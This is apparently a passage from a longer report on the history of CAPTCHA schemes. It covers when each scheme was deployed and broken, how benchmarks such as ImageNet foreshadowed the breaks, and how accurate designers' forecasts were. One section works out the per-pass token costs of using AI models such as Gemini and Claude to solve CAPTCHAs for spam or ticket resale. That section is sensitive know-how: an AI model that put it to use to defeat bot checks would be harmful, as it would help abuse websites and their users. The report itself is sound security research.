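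Training was possible because a computer can generate any number of these puzzles along with their answers. The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA requires this, but the same property gives an attacker who can imitate the generator unlimited training examples. The imitation does not have to be perfect, since the model still passed 71.0% of real challenges, about 12 percentage points below its pass rate on the generated ones.

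Some failures by general models have even less to do with the puzzle. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' model passed 11.4% of challenges. It averaged 56.6% on the four types that submitted the answer automatically, but passed no more than 0.5% on any of the 16 that required pressing a button. Training on 600 examples of each type raised the overall figure to 70.5%, partly because the model learned to finish the task.

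A purpose-built program can also fail. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), Wu and colleagues trained a model the same size as Wang's separately for each type of puzzle, but it passed only 36% of sliding puzzles and 28% of rotation puzzles. Those rates reflect the limits of one model and one way of training it, so they don't establish that either type is safe. Zhang and Zhou cite an earlier attack that used an ordinary object detector to solve five common sliding CAPTCHAs with a success rate above 87.5%.

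The same caution applies to new designs meant to stop AI agents. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes a CAPTCHA in which a shape appears only when parts of the picture move, so an agent that looks at one screenshot at a time may miss it. A program written to solve the puzzle could compare successive frames, so the design needs testing against such programs as well as against agents.

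### What a model's answer costs

*COGNITION* (2025) criticises earlier studies for focusing on accuracy and neglecting solving time, retry limits and cost. These factors determine whether an attack is practical at scale, so a model that passes most challenges can still be a poor choice for an attacker.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text or an equivalent amount of image data. In the Bern study, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 9,429 tokens on each rotation puzzle and passed 70%, so each pass took about 13,500 tokens. Human solvers cost up to 0.4 cents an answer in 2023. To match that price, Gemini would have to cost no more than about 30 cents per million tokens. On the insect puzzle, with less reasoning, it used 1,426 tokens and passed every time, so it would match the human price at about $2.80 per million. The script costs practically nothing to run.

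Claude Sonnet 5 costs 15 to 27 cents per challenge on reCAPTCHA's grids. That would be far too expensive for opening spam accounts but not for reselling concert tickets, and it may not matter much to someone whose agent encounters one CAPTCHA while booking a trip.

An attacker who needs many passes can avoid these charges by training a small model and running it on their own computers. Wang and colleagues used 16 data-centre graphics processors for training, a substantial cost for one attacker. But they released their code and data, and Zhang and colleagues released a trained model, so later attackers may not have to pay for all of that work again.

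## How the lifespans compare and whether the breaks could be foreseen

Eight of the schemes covered so far have start dates good enough to compare. The table lists when each scheme went into use, the first published results above 1% and above 50% of challenges solved, the first generic solver for that type of puzzle, and the date the scheme was withdrawn.

| Scheme | Deployed | First above 1% | First above 50% | First generic solver for the type | Withdrawn |
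|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy at Yahoo | 2001 | 2002 (about 20%) | September 2002 (83%) | 2014 | August 2004 |
| Microsoft's characters and arcs | 2002–2004 | April 2008 (61%, estimated) | April 2008 | 2014 | not available |
| Yahoo's random characters | August 2004 | Late 2004 (45.7%) | April 2008 (60%, estimated) | 2014 | March 2008 |
| Asirra | March 2007 | March 2008 (10.3%) | February 2014 (88%, calculated) | 2025 | not available |
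| reCAPTCHA's scanned words | 2007 | December 2009 (5%) | 2013 (99.8%, synthetic images) | 2014 | Replaced from December 2014 |
| reCAPTCHA's first audio test | 2007–2008 | 2008 (58%) | 2008 | 2011 | 2008 |
| reCAPTCHA's image grids | December 2014 | 2016 (70.78%) | 2016 | 2025 | Still in use in 2026 |
| hCaptcha's grids at Cloudflare | April 2020 | April 2021 (95.93%) | April 2021 | 2025 | not available |

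Some of the start dates are approximate. Asirra was online by 14 March 2007, when Heilmann (2007) replied to a mailing-list message that linked to a test version. Guerar and colleagues date Microsoft's test to 2002, while Chellapilla and Simard reported it in use in 2004. hCaptcha ran on other websites before Cloudflare adopted it, so its lifespan was longer than the table implies. The table omits Google's own text test and most of the newer puzzles because their start dates are too uncertain.

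In every row of the table, a program built for the particular scheme broke it before a generic solver did. Generic solvers reduced the work needed to attack later schemes of the same type.

### How far the end point moves a lifespan

| Scheme | To first result above 1% | To first result above 50% | To withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | Under 21 months | 9–21 months | About 3 years |
| Microsoft's characters and arcs | 3–6 years | 3–6 years | not available |
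| Yahoo's random characters | Under 5 months | 3.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Asirra | 1 year | 6.9 years | not available |
| reCAPTCHA's scanned words | 2–3 years | 5–7 years | 7–8 years |
| reCAPTCHA's first audio test | Under 2 years | Under 2 years | Under 2 years |
| reCAPTCHA's image grids | 1–2 years | 1–2 years | More than 11 years |
| hCaptcha's grids at Cloudflare | 1 year | 1 year | not available |

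With a 1% threshold, six of the eight schemes lasted no more than about two years. Raising the threshold to 50% makes Asirra's lifespan almost seven times as long and Yahoo's at least nine times as long. It also changes the order, moving Yahoo's random characters from the shortest lifespan to one of the four longest. The threshold makes no difference for Microsoft's test, reCAPTCHA's two newer tests or hCaptcha, because the first published attack on each passed more than half of the challenges.

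Measuring lifespans up to withdrawal changes the comparison again. Yahoo dropped EZ-Gimpy about two years after the Berkeley result, while Google has kept its image grids for about ten years since the first published attack. Risk scoring alongside the grids probably explains much of that difference.

The break dates are all upper limits, because a program may have worked long before anyone published it. *Machine learning attacks against the Asirra CAPTCHA* appeared as a preprint in March 2008 and at a conference in October. The Newcastle researchers told Microsoft about their attack seven months before they published it. *Classification, Detection and Segmentation of Deformable Animals in Images*, a thesis completed in July 2011, reported an improvement of more than 30% in the chance of breaking Asirra, but the paper usually cited for that result came out in 2012. Hossen and Hei had collected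 their hCaptcha challenges by July 2020, nine months before their paper appeared.

Delays of seven to twelve months make little difference to a lifespan of seven years, but they could account for most of a lifespan of one year. The shortest figures in the table are therefore the least reliable in relative terms. If spammers had working programs and kept them secret, the true lifespans were shorter still, by an unknown amount.

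### Did later schemes last less long?

The two newest schemes, the grids of reCAPTCHA and hCaptcha, each faced an attack with a success rate above 50% within about two years. Four of the six older schemes lasted longer before such an attack. This comparison alone doesn't establish that CAPTCHAs now wear out faster.

The numbers only weakly support this. The rank correlation between deployment date and lifespan, using the midpoint of each range, is about 0.2 for the 1% threshold and −0.4 for the 50% threshold. A correlation of −1 would mean that every later scheme fell sooner, and 1 that every later scheme lasted longer, so 0.2 would mean that later schemes lasted slightly longer. Even with no trend, eight schemes would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.4 about one time in three.

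A larger sample can mislead too. The survey by Guerar and colleagues gives creation years and break rates for many smaller schemes. Five of them are enough to show the problem:

| Scheme | Created | Break above 50% | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3dcaptcha | 2006 | 2014 (58%) | 8 |
| Teabag 3D | 2006 | 2012 (76%) | 6 |
| NuCaptcha, with moving letters | 2008 | 2012 (90%) | 4 |
| HelloCAPTCHA, with animated letters | 2010 | 2012 (up to 100%, depending on the version) | 2 |
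| Megaupload | 2010 | 2010 (78%) | 0 |

Lifespans seem to shrink steadily from eight years to none, mainly because the older schemes had been around longer when someone tested them. All five breaks appeared between 2010 and 2014, and one group of researchers was responsible for three of them.

Any list of broken schemes has a related bias toward short lifespans among recent schemes. The survey covers work up to 2020, so a scheme from 2016 can appear in it as broken only if it lasted four years or less. Schemes that are still unbroken, or that nobody has attacked, are left out of the comparison. A fair test would have to include them and account for the time they had already survived.

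The eight main cases have their own selection bias. Researchers attack famous schemes because a result against Google or Microsoft attracts attention, and famous schemes are also the ones with good records. A small website's home-made puzzle may have lasted much longer because nobody bothered to attack it.

Asirra and reCAPTCHA's scanned words lasted longest before attacks reached a 50% success rate. Both started in 2007 and lasted until 2013 or 2014, when deep neural networks had just become the leading method for recognising images. No picture scheme deployed after that lasted more than two years by the same measure, but the table contains only two such schemes.

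### Sudden breaks and gradual ones

A break looks sudden when the published share of challenges that programs solve jumps from almost none to most. At least three things can cause such a jump, and only one of them requires programs to have improved suddenly.

To pass an Asirra challenge, a program had to classify all 12 photographs correctly. It needed about 68% accuracy per photograph to pass 1% of challenges and about 94% to pass half. Programs reached the first level by March 2008 and the second some time between 2012 and February 2014. Asirra's break was therefore gradual, even though the success rate per challenge rose steeply near the end.

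Progress against Asirra may have been even more gradual than the published figures suggest. The 92.9% accuracy that Parkhi and colleagues reported on Asirra in 2012 came from a program that used only the shape of the animal's face. On their own collection of pet photographs, adding fur texture raised accuracy from 94.21% to 95.37%, but they had too few Asirra photographs to train the program to use texture there. The same gain on Asirra would have raised accuracy to about 94% and the success rate on full challenges to about 48%, nearly two years before the Kaggle result.

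Attacks on Yahoo's random-character CAPTCHA also improved gradually, from a 45.7% success rate in 2004 to an estimated 60% in 2008. The two figures come from different teams and methods, and the second includes an assumed recognition rate, so the real improvement could have been larger or smaller.

The second possible cause is a new method, and the best example is reCAPTCHA's scanned words. Attackers reported a 5% success rate in 2009 and claimed 10% and then 30% in 2010. A general tool scored zero in 2011. In 2013 Google's network, which read the whole string without cutting it into letters, reached 99.8%. Programs could now do something they couldn't do before, so this break was sudden. The jump is exaggerated, though, because Google tested on synthetic images and could make as many training examples as it wanted. In 2014 an attack that outsiders built for reCAPTCHA's words passed only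 40.4%.

The third cause is that nobody had tried an attack, or at least nobody had published one. The first published attack on hCaptcha's grids had a 95.93% success rate, but programs could already recognise the nine kinds of everyday object in them before 2020. Similarly, the 2016 attack on reCAPTCHA's image grids used recognition services that companies were already selling.

Microsoft's arcs are an even clearer case, because the 2008 attack used only pixel counts and simple shape rules. It needed no new discovery, and a programmer could probably have written it in the year Microsoft deployed the test. The lifespan of three to six years therefore mostly measures how long it took for someone capable to examine the test closely and publish the result.

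EZ-Gimpy partly fits this category too. The break was sudden for Yahoo, with published success rates rising from about 20% to 83% within 2002. But the method behind the second figure already existed, and Malik and Mori adapted it in five days.

reCAPTCHA's audio test went up and down instead. Programs passed 58% of the first version in 2008, 1.5% of a later one in 2011 and 99.1% of another in May 2012. Stiltwalker's makers then gave up on the version of July 2012. According to Guerar and colleagues, Sano and his co-authors passed 52% of the version in use in 2013, in which several voices overlapped. They used hidden Markov models, a long-established way of recognising speech as a sequence of sounds. The changes in this series come as much from Google's redesigns as from better programs, so neither "sudden" nor "gradual" describes the whole of it. The first version, the one in the table, fell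 to the first published attempt.

### What public benchmarks measured

If breaks follow progress in AI, designers might foresee them by watching public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare their programs.

The oldest relevant benchmark is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In 2003 a convolutional neural network reached an error rate of 0.4% on it, the best known at the time. About a year later, in the 2004 attacks, Chellapilla and Simard used convolutional networks to read distorted characters at Yahoo, Register.com and Mailblocks. Chellapilla and colleagues later used the same type of network for their comparison with people.

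MNIST was an imperfect guide to performance on CAPTCHAs, however. In the 2004 attacks, the networks misread between 4% and 18% of characters, at least ten times the error rate on MNIST. MNIST also presents one digit at a time, so it does not test whether a program can find characters in a cluttered image, which was the harder part of reading a CAPTCHA.

ImageNet was the most important benchmark for photographs. In its annual competition, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph and was marked wrong only if none of them was correct. The table combines the winning error rates from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) with the dates of CAPTCHA results.

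| Year | Winning error rate | CAPTCHA events |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Thesis with the improved Asirra result |
| 2012 | 16.4% | A program passes an estimated 42% of Asirra's challenges |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Google's network reads reCAPTCHA's distorted text |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Asirra reaches a calculated 88%; Google launches image grids |
| 2015 | 3.57% | |
| 2016 | not available | A program passes 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges |
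| 2017 | 2.25% | |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task, and programs passed that level in 2015. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017.

The large drop in 2012 came from AlexNet, a deep convolutional network built at the University of Toronto. The best competing team that year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Researchers still disagree about how surprising AlexNet should have been. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared it with the progress between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet was about three years ahead of that trend if progress is measured in percentage points, four years if each year is expected to cut the error rate by the same proportion, and six years if progress is measured by one divided by the error rate.

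AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, since going from 50% wrong to 49% is easier than halving an error rate of 2%. But two earlier years of results are too few to show which curve was right. AlexNet was a jump on all three measures, though it might have looked smaller or larger against a longer trend.

Image grids that divide one photograph into squares depend on object detection, and ImageNet had a contest for this too. Programs were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a program finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. The best result almost doubled in a year, from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. The 2014 winner could also use training data from outside the contest. COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, appeared in 2014 and became a standard way to train and test detectors.

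Results on audio CAPTCHAs show how much ready-made speech recognisers had improved. Sphinx passed 1% of eBay's challenges in 2009. In July 2012, a recogniser that seems to have been the one in Google's Chrome browser passed 56% of Slashdot's. In 2017, a combination of six public services passed 85% of reCAPTCHA's.

The last kind of public progress is in models that connect images with text. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested it on reCAPTCHA's grids in September 2026.

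| Skill | Earlier public result | Matching CAPTCHA result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming single characters | MNIST, 0.4% error, 2003 | Yahoo and other text tests, 2004 | About 1 year |
| Reading whole strings | Street View house numbers, over 96%, 2013 | reCAPTCHA's distorted text, 2013 | None, as one paper reported both |
| Classifying photographs | ImageNet, 16.4% error, 2012 | Asirra, February 2014 | 1–2 years |
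| Classifying photographs | ImageNet, 6.7% error, 2014 | reCAPTCHA's first picture challenges, 2016 | About 2 years |
| Classifying photographs | ImageNet, 2.25% error, 2017 | hCaptcha, April 2021 | 3–4 years |
| Finding objects | ImageNet detection, 43.9%, 2014 | reCAPTCHA's street scenes, 2021 | About 7 years |
| Recognising speech | Slashdot's audio test, 56%, July 2012 | reCAPTCHA's spoken digits, 2017 | About 5 years |
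| Matching images to text | CLIP, January 2021 | reCAPTCHA's grids without training, September 2026 | More than 5 years |

A scheme may not have stayed safe throughout a long lead time. Programs had passed 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges before anyone tried CLIP on the grids, and other attackers may have used object detectors on street scenes well before 2021. Guerar and colleagues list a 2018 attack with a 79% success rate against the version of reCAPTCHA then described as new.

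### The case that designers had warning

The image grids are the best argument that the breaks could be foreseen. Google introduced them in December 2014. Earlier that year, a Google team had won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 6.7%, close to the human figure. Google therefore already held the record for recognising photographs when it began using that task to test whether visitors were human. The result was a warning that programs could pass the test, though Google may have understood this well, since it used the grids alongside risk scoring. The ImageNet contest later ended because programs did so well at it, and Cloudflare began using hCaptcha's grids more than two years after that.

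Attackers also benefited directly from the benchmark, because the best teams released their networks. Sermanet won the Dogs vs. Cats contest with OverFeat, which had an error rate of 14.2% in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Berkeley's entry came second, and the network KDnuggets thought it used had an error rate of 19.2% in the ImageNet competition. According to FastML, anyone could download pre-trained networks from both groups while the Dogs vs. Cats contest was still running. The company Clarifai won the ImageNet classification contest in 2013 and later sold the recognition service that gave the best result in the 2016 attack on reCAPTCHA.

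OverFeat's two results also show that a CAPTCHA can be much easier than the benchmark. The network was wrong on one ImageNet photograph in seven, but Sermanet's entry misclassified only about one pet photograph in 90. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, while Asirra had two. A designer who waited for ImageNet to be solved before replacing Asirra would have acted too late.

### The case that the warnings are clearer in hindsight

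Until 2012, a designer who checked the benchmark results would have been reassured. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 misclassified more than a quarter of the photographs, and progress between the two years was slow. But those results did not cover deep learning, the method that mattered most. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep learning model in either year, and quotes three leading deep learning researchers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest.

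Microsoft's CAPTCHA researchers had used convolutional networks against text tests eight years before AlexNet, so they were better placed than most to notice the potential of these networks. But success on small images of single letters gave little indication of how well the same approach would work on photographs.

Choosing a benchmark is another difficulty. A designer who wanted to know in 2011 whether Asirra was still safe could have looked at the PASCAL challenge, an annual contest in finding objects in photographs. Parkhi and colleagues report that a leading detector reached an average precision of only 31.7% on cats and 22.1% on dogs, compared with 54% on bicycles. Cats and dogs were among the harder objects to find, which suggested that they were a good choice for Asirra.

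Yet when the researchers trained the same detector to look for faces instead of whole bodies, it became the basis of the program that classified 92.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly. The PASCAL task was to find where in a picture an animal was, which Asirra didn't require; a program only had to decide whether the animal was a cat. Both benchmarks dealt with cats and dogs, and only the eventual result shows which figure a designer should have trusted.

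If a designer had decided in advance to retire a picture CAPTCHA once programs matched people on ImageNet, that point would have come in 2015. This was at least ten months after Sermanet's result had made Asirra useless. It was also soon after Google launched its image grids, but before the 2016 attack on them, and about five years before Cloudflare switched to hCaptcha. The rule therefore works for the two later schemes but fails for Asirra. A limit of 20% error would have worked for all three, but in 2011 nobody had a good reason to choose that number.

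Benchmarks also measured the wrong skill for many schemes. In the 2004 attack on Google's test, a program that recognised 89% of separated characters passed only 4.89% of challenges because it could rarely separate them. In 2009, programs trained on one site's digits passed most of eBay's audio challenges, while a standard speech recogniser passed 1%. Someone judging by progress in ordinary speech recognition would have expected eBay's test to last years longer than it did.

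Many attacks did not depend on progress in AI, and Guerar and colleagues list several. Minteye showed a picture that a visitor had to untwist with a slider. Twisting a picture lengthens its edges, so an attacker could add up the edge lengths at each slider position and choose the position with the smallest total. That attack appeared in 2013, about a year after the scheme. Another program passed 65.1% of the sliding puzzles from a company called Capy by using the JPEG image format to measure how continuous the picture looked. With minor changes, it passed 98.1% of the puzzles in a scheme called Garb and 20% of those in KeyCAPTCHA. Nobody could have foreseen either attack from benchmarks of object recognition, but a careful review of the designs might have revealed them.

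Public benchmarks were therefore most useful for picture grids after 2012, when the task was close to the benchmark task and the winning models were free to download. They were much less useful for distorted text and almost irrelevant for schemes with a shortcut in their design.

### Forecasts and how they fared

Designers' forecasts were usually too optimistic. Blum, von Ahn and Langford hoped in 2002 for tests that would last many years, but EZ-Gimpy was broken the same year. Baird and Luk, who designed the text test BaffleText, hoped for images that would baffle every OCR program "for years to come". They believed BaffleText had the strongest defences of any known CAPTCHA, partly because the Berkeley attack on EZ-Gimpy had failed against it. They also asked how anyone could verify this systematically, and set up a website where other researchers could attack the test.

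Microsoft's estimates were more specific, so they are easier to check. In 2005 its researchers calculated that their arcs would keep programs below one pass in 10,000 attempts. By 2008 the estimated pass rate was about 61%, roughly 6,000 times as high. Their more general claim, that the strength of a text test depended on how hard its characters were to separate, held up much better. Programs that still cut text into letters struggled with crowded characters for nearly another decade.

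Elson and colleagues expected a program to pass Asirra no more than once in 54,000 attempts "barring a major advance in machine vision". Their estimate depended on an informal poll. According to Kaggle's account, quoted in a description of the dataset on Hugging Face, the computer vision experts polled doubted that a program could classify more than 60% of the photographs correctly without a major advance in the field. About a year after Asirra appeared, Golle's program classified 82.7% correctly.

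The forecast was wrong even with its condition about a major advance, because Golle's support-vector machines were already standard tools. The experts seem to have underestimated how well existing methods could do this task with thousands of labelled examples. They may have been thinking of how hard it is to model an animal's body, which Golle's program did not have to do.

People who attacked CAPTCHAs, or tested other people's attacks, generally made better predictions. In April 2002 Malik said he could defeat EZ-Gimpy fairly easily, and he had done so by September. Bursztein and colleagues wrote in 2011 that beating the best crowded text would require programs that recognised letters without separating them first, and Google's network did this two years later. Bock and colleagues warned in 2017 that spoken phrases would not protect reCAPTCHA's audio test for long. By December 2018 a program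 was passing about 90% of the spoken-phrase tests.

In 2018, Ye and colleagues doubted that sites could protect text CAPTCHAs for long by adding faint patterns that mislead a neural network. Guerar and colleagues describe a 2020 solver by Na and co-authors that defeated such CAPTCHAs by continuing to learn from a few new examples.

Attackers were sometimes wrong too. In 2008 Yan and El Ahmad doubted that one segmentation attack could handle every text scheme, but in 2016 Yan helped write one that worked on all ten schemes tested. After breaking three audio tests, Tam and colleagues recommended phrases as a safer replacement. Some designers did see the general pattern early, including von Ahn and colleagues, who expected in 2003 that their tests would eventually be broken.

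The attackers' better record is less impressive than it looks, because they mostly predicted that a defence would fail, and nearly every defence did. Someone who knew nothing about the schemes could have done almost as well by always predicting failure. Malik's forecast and the one from 2011 deserve more credit, because Malik was predicting something he was about to attempt, and the 2011 forecast included the method that would work.

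Atwood made a more useful forecast after his claim about "unbreakable" tests failed. He wrote in Coding Horror in 2008 that the best short-term protection might be a large variety of CAPTCHAs, because attackers wrote their tools for specific targets and would not bother to adapt one for a site with little to steal. That was good advice for several years, but it became less useful as generic solvers reduced the work needed to attack each new scheme. By 2024, one program could pass about 20% of the text challenges on live websites it had not encountered before.

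Counting earlier cases would have predicted how long these schemes lasted better than most of the designers' estimates did. When Google launched its image grids in December 2014, programs had passed 1% of challenges on all six older schemes in the table, and on four of them within two years of launch. On that record, the chance of a published break by the end of 2016 was about two in three, and one appeared that year. By April 2020, five of seven schemes had been broken within two years, and hCaptcha's grids at Cloudflare then lasted a year. With only six or seven cases, the estimate is rough, and it applies best to large services that researchers want to attack. But it doesn't depend on a judgment about machine vision, which the experts polled for Asirra got wrong.
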